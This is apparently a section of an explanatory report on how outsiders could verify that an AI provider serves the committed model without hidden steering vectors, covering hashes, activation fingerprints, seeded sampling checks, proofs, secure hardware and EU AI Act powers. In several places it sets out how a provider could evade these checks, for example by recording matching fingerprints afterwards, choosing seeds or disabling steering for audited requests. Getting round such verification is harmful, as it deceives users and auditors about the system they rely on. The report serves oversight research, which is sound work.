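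Scale also makes the effect much easier for the provider to measure. At ten million answers a day, the 330,000 answers needed to detect this effect are less than an hour of traffic, so the provider could quickly confirm that its steering works. An outside auditor would have to pay for every one of those answers and collect as many again from a reference model.

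## What would let an outsider verify the system that is served?

An outsider can verify the served system, rather than guess from the model's behavior, if the provider commits in advance to what it will run and lets someone check that real answers came from it. A verifier can rerun sampled requests on a trusted copy, demand a cryptographic proof, rely on secure hardware that signs a record of what it ran, or read the serving code. Researchers designed many of these checks to catch providers that save money by serving a cheaper model, and some of the checks would miss steering, which doesn't save money.

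### Committing to a whole system

A provider can commit to a file without revealing it by publishing its hash, a short string calculated from the contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the weights. A hash of the weights alone doesn't rule out steering, because the vector can sit in the serving software. Camargo therefore proposes a signed record of everything that shapes an answer:

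R = Sign(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

Here H is the hash function, θ the weights, I the runtime policy (including any steering), S the sampling settings, C the serving code and t the time. A fuller version adds the hidden prompt and the retrieval setup. An outsider could compare records from two dates and learn that the runtime policy had changed without learning what was in it.

A signed receipt proves little by itself because, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, it is only a statement by the party under suspicion. Someone still has to show that the record corresponds to the answers the model served.

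### Rerunning requests on a trusted copy

A verifier with the weights, the full prompt and the served answer can run all the text through its own copy of the model in one pass, which is faster than generating the answer again. The recomputation test described earlier compares full activations, but these take up too much space to keep for every request, so providers can store small fingerprints of them instead.

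*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest values in the last layer's activations, with their positions, once every 32 tokens. Each record takes 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes the values and counts how many differ in rough size. Honest runs on different hardware and software had at most 28 mismatches. Runs with an altered system prompt had at least 67, even when the only change was a short instruction to praise tacos. A threshold of 38 therefore separated the two groups without error, though the researchers chose it after looking at the errors in honest runs.

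Ong and colleagues didn't test steering. A vector strong enough to make every answer mention a bridge would probably disturb the largest values as much as the taco instruction did. They expect minor changes to prompts or weights to be much harder to detect, and weak steering presumably would be too.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) makes a fingerprint of the activations by multiplying them by a random matrix, which shrinks them to a few numbers. The fingerprint detected weights compressed to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999, using two tokens.

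Both kinds of fingerprint share a flaw described in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). A provider can produce any text, run the model it claims to serve over that text afterwards, and record fingerprints that match. A provider trying to save compute by not running that model would gain nothing from this, but a provider that steers already runs the full model, and one more pass without the steering vector takes little extra compute.

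Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by also checking how the provider chose each token. Many services sample by adding random noise to every logit and picking the highest total. If the provider and the verifier generate the noise from the same seed, they should nearly always pick the same token. Suppose steering raises the logit of "Eiffel" by 3 at a temperature of 1:

| | "butter" | "Eiffel" |
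|---|---|---|
| Logit without steering | 5 | 2 |
| Noise from the shared seed | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Total the verifier calculates | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Total in the steered service | 5.3 | 6.1 |

The service outputs "Eiffel", but in the verifier's copy, the total for "butter" is 2.2 higher. Rounding errors change the choice only when two totals are almost tied, so a gap this large is suspicious. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly.

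This method detected 4-bit compression within 300 tokens. Its closest test to weak steering used a simulated bug that picked at random among the most likely tokens 1% of the time. The method detected the bug in a small Llama model. In a larger Qwen model, its standard score couldn't distinguish the mildest version of the bug from differences between honest hosts, but scores that gave more weight to rare large gaps could.

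The verifier or the user should choose the seed. A provider that chose the seed could try many on the unsteered model and serve the answer it preferred, and that answer would pass verification.

Anyone can already check a service that runs published weights by requesting answers at temperature 0, which needs no seed, but the provider could turn steering off for those requests. Outsiders can't use either method on a closed model, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, because they don't have the weights. The provider would have to give a copy of the weights and any hidden prompt to someone both sides trust.

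### How many requests would need checking?

Checking every answer would take a lot of computation, so many proposals check a random sample. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the provider publishes a commitment to its weights and attaches to each answer a commitment to the logits it used. The auditor poses as an ordinary user and reveals itself only after the answer arrives. The provider must then prove how far its logits were from those of the committed model.

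In the prototype, secure hardware takes 400 to 900 times as long to produce this proof as the service took to produce the answer. Few requests need a proof, so the scheme reduced the service's throughput by 1% or less. It detected at least 42% of answers from a substituted model, but in some tests only 1.3% of answers from a mildly compressed one. The researchers had tested only thousands of requests, so they extrapolated to estimate a false positive rate of no more than 1 in 100,000.

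Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, because cheating on fewer would save too little money. Conditional steering can affect a much smaller share of requests. The table shows how many requests an auditor must check for a 95% chance of catching at least one steered answer. The last row uses Anthropic's estimate for the original Fable 5 safeguard.

| Share of requests steered | Check catches every steered answer | Catches 1 in 10 | Catches 1 in 100 |
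|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 29 | about 300 |
| 10% | 29 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 0.03% | about 10,000 | about 100,000 | about 1 million |

In the worst case, a million audits of ordinary requests would produce about three real detections and, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, ten false ones.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can show that an answer follows from committed weights without the provider revealing them. Early systems were far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite one that took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Newer systems prove only a random sample of the computation.

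*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides the computation for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into 163 chunks. The provider commits to the values passed between chunks, and only then learns which chunks it must prove. Proving five took 21 minutes. The first and last chunks are always among the five, so a single wrong chunk elsewhere has a 3 in 161 chance of being in the sample.

Lim and Yong don't discuss steering, but it matches their hardest case because the chunk in which the provider adds the vector is wrong, while every later chunk correctly processes the steered values. An auditor would need about 160 audits for a 95% chance of catching steering that affects every request. The proof also covers an integer version of the model, which can behave differently from the ordinary one. For TinyLlama, a much smaller model with 1.1 billion parameters, the two versions chose the same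 top token about 85% of the time. Such a proof therefore can't show that an earlier answer from the ordinary service was unsteered.

Song's design works with the service as it normally runs. The provider commits to its weights, hidden prompt and sampling rule, and outsiders can check a proof for an individual answer. Secretly swapping the hidden prompt would break the commitment. But by default, a provider can get nearly half of the computation wrong and still pass. Steering at one layer of an 80-layer model would probably affect no more than a few per cent of the computation. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much computation and still might not catch it. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output by a provider that runs the full computation, and steering comes close to fitting that description. The system is also at an early stage, and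 one proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model took 450 seconds.

### Hardware that signs what it runs

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that runs software in encrypted memory, out of reach of the machine's operator. When the software starts, the chip hashes it and signs the result, a process called attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the main processor and the graphics processor each supply a signed report that a remote user can check before trusting the machine.

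In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) extend this to individual answers. They publish the hashes of the model and the software in a public log, and anyone can rebuild the software to confirm its hash. A signature ties each answer to the prompt, the model's hash and the model's result in an earlier safety audit.

This would expose a steering vector only if the signed record covered everything that can alter activations. With the vLLM plug-in described earlier, an operator can change the vector for every request without changing the code or its hash at launch. The software would have to reject these vectors or add their hashes to the record. A provider could also send some requests to ordinary servers, so users would need to check the signature on every answer.

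Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected graphics processor. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of protected graphics processors below 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one, though Guo and colleagues cite a figure of about 20%. According to *OTRO* (2026), Meta, Microsoft and Google are building services on such hardware. The services are meant to provide confidentiality, which doesn't require a provider to disclose its runtime policy.

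Users also have to trust the chip maker, and researchers have found several ways to attack these environments. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same check on hardware from different makers, but then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model. Song notes that this kind of attestation doesn't cover Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips.

Secure hardware can also recompute selected parts of a provider's computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that backdoors planted in a model's weights caused deviations several orders of magnitude larger than rounding errors. A strong steering vector should be just as easy to detect, but only if the recomputed part includes the steered layer.

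### Reading the serving code

An inspector with access to all of the serving code could establish the cause directly by finding the instruction that adds a vector, the file that contains it and the condition that switches it on. The attack model in *TensorCommitments* (2026) includes code injected into the serving software, so an inspector needs to check more than the files a provider calls its model. Camargo also proposes a signed, tamper-evident log of policy changes, which would show whether a vector was in use on the day of a disputed answer.

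A provider could show an inspector one version of the code and run another, so someone also has to verify what is running, for example by attestation. Because a steering vector's effect can change with its strength, the inspector would also have to run the model with and without the vector, at the strength the provider uses.

Even perfect verification wouldn't show that a policy is acceptable. A provider that openly declared a vector favouring a sponsor's products could pass all of these checks. Camargo concludes that people still have to judge whether the policy is fair and lawful.

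### Why providers keep the system secret

Providers have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Weights and hidden prompts are valuable to competitors, and some verification methods could leak information about them. Song notes that if rounding errors sometimes prevent an honest provider from producing a proof, the failure can reveal something about hidden activations. Anthropic justified hiding the Fable 5 safeguard by arguing that users can probe a visible one. Verification also costs money, and Guo and colleagues warn that secure graphics processors could require companies to redesign their infrastructure.

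These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they don't justify hiding that an intervention exists. A provider can publish a hash, or show its code to an inspector under a confidentiality agreement, without helping competitors. It can also announce that it restricts a subject without publishing the classifier's exact boundary. The argument about probing counts mainly against putting a notice on every affected answer.

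### Proposals after the Fable 5 episode

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that hidden interventions undermine the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. Anthropic's document for Claude says the model should help as well as it can or make clear where it is holding back. Plausibly, a safeguard that silently weakened answers made the service do the opposite. Forethought also worries that once companies can easily make hidden interventions, governments will pressure them to do so for other purposes.

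It proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter or degrade answers under certain conditions, and that they announce disclosed ones prominently. The second requirement matters because Anthropic disclosed the Fable 5 safeguard only deep in the system card. The pledge wouldn't cover steering applied to every request.

A second proposal would fill that gap by having companies either declare that their existing standards apply equally to every deployed system or write a "system spec" describing how the whole service behaves. An undisclosed vector that pushed answers away from the spec, conditionally or not, would then break a public commitment.

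Forethought would rely first on employees to enforce a developer's pledges. They should be able to blow the whistle on a hidden intervention as they would on a breach of the model's own standards. This requires no new technology, but it works only if someone who knows about the intervention recognises the problem and is willing to risk reporting it. Forethought calls the protection from such pledges "rather weak" and expects third-party verification to follow.

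### What can outsiders demand now?

Most outsiders have no right to inspect a commercial language model. The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Articles 91 and 92 of the Act let it request documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and seek access to the model through its API or other technical means, including source code. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

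These powers could probably reach the serving code, but only as part of an investigation. Article 92 concerns the model, and a provider might argue that a vector in its serving software isn't part of the model. However, Article 75 lets the Commission's AI Office supervise systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. The Commission can evaluate a model when a provider's documents aren't enough to establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, but a user who suspects steering can't order an inspection.

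Hidden steering may be legal. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Camargo points out that a slight tilt may do no measurable harm to any one person. Article 87 protects people who report infringements of the Act, so an employee who reported lawful steering might not be protected.

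In September 2026, the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had voluntarily committed to hosting embedded third-party evaluators and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match this. An evaluator inside a company could hold the trusted copy that outsiders lack and compare it with live traffic. But hosting alone doesn't give evaluators access to the serving code. They would expose covert steering only if they could inspect the production servers, choose which requests to check and publish their findings without the company's approval.
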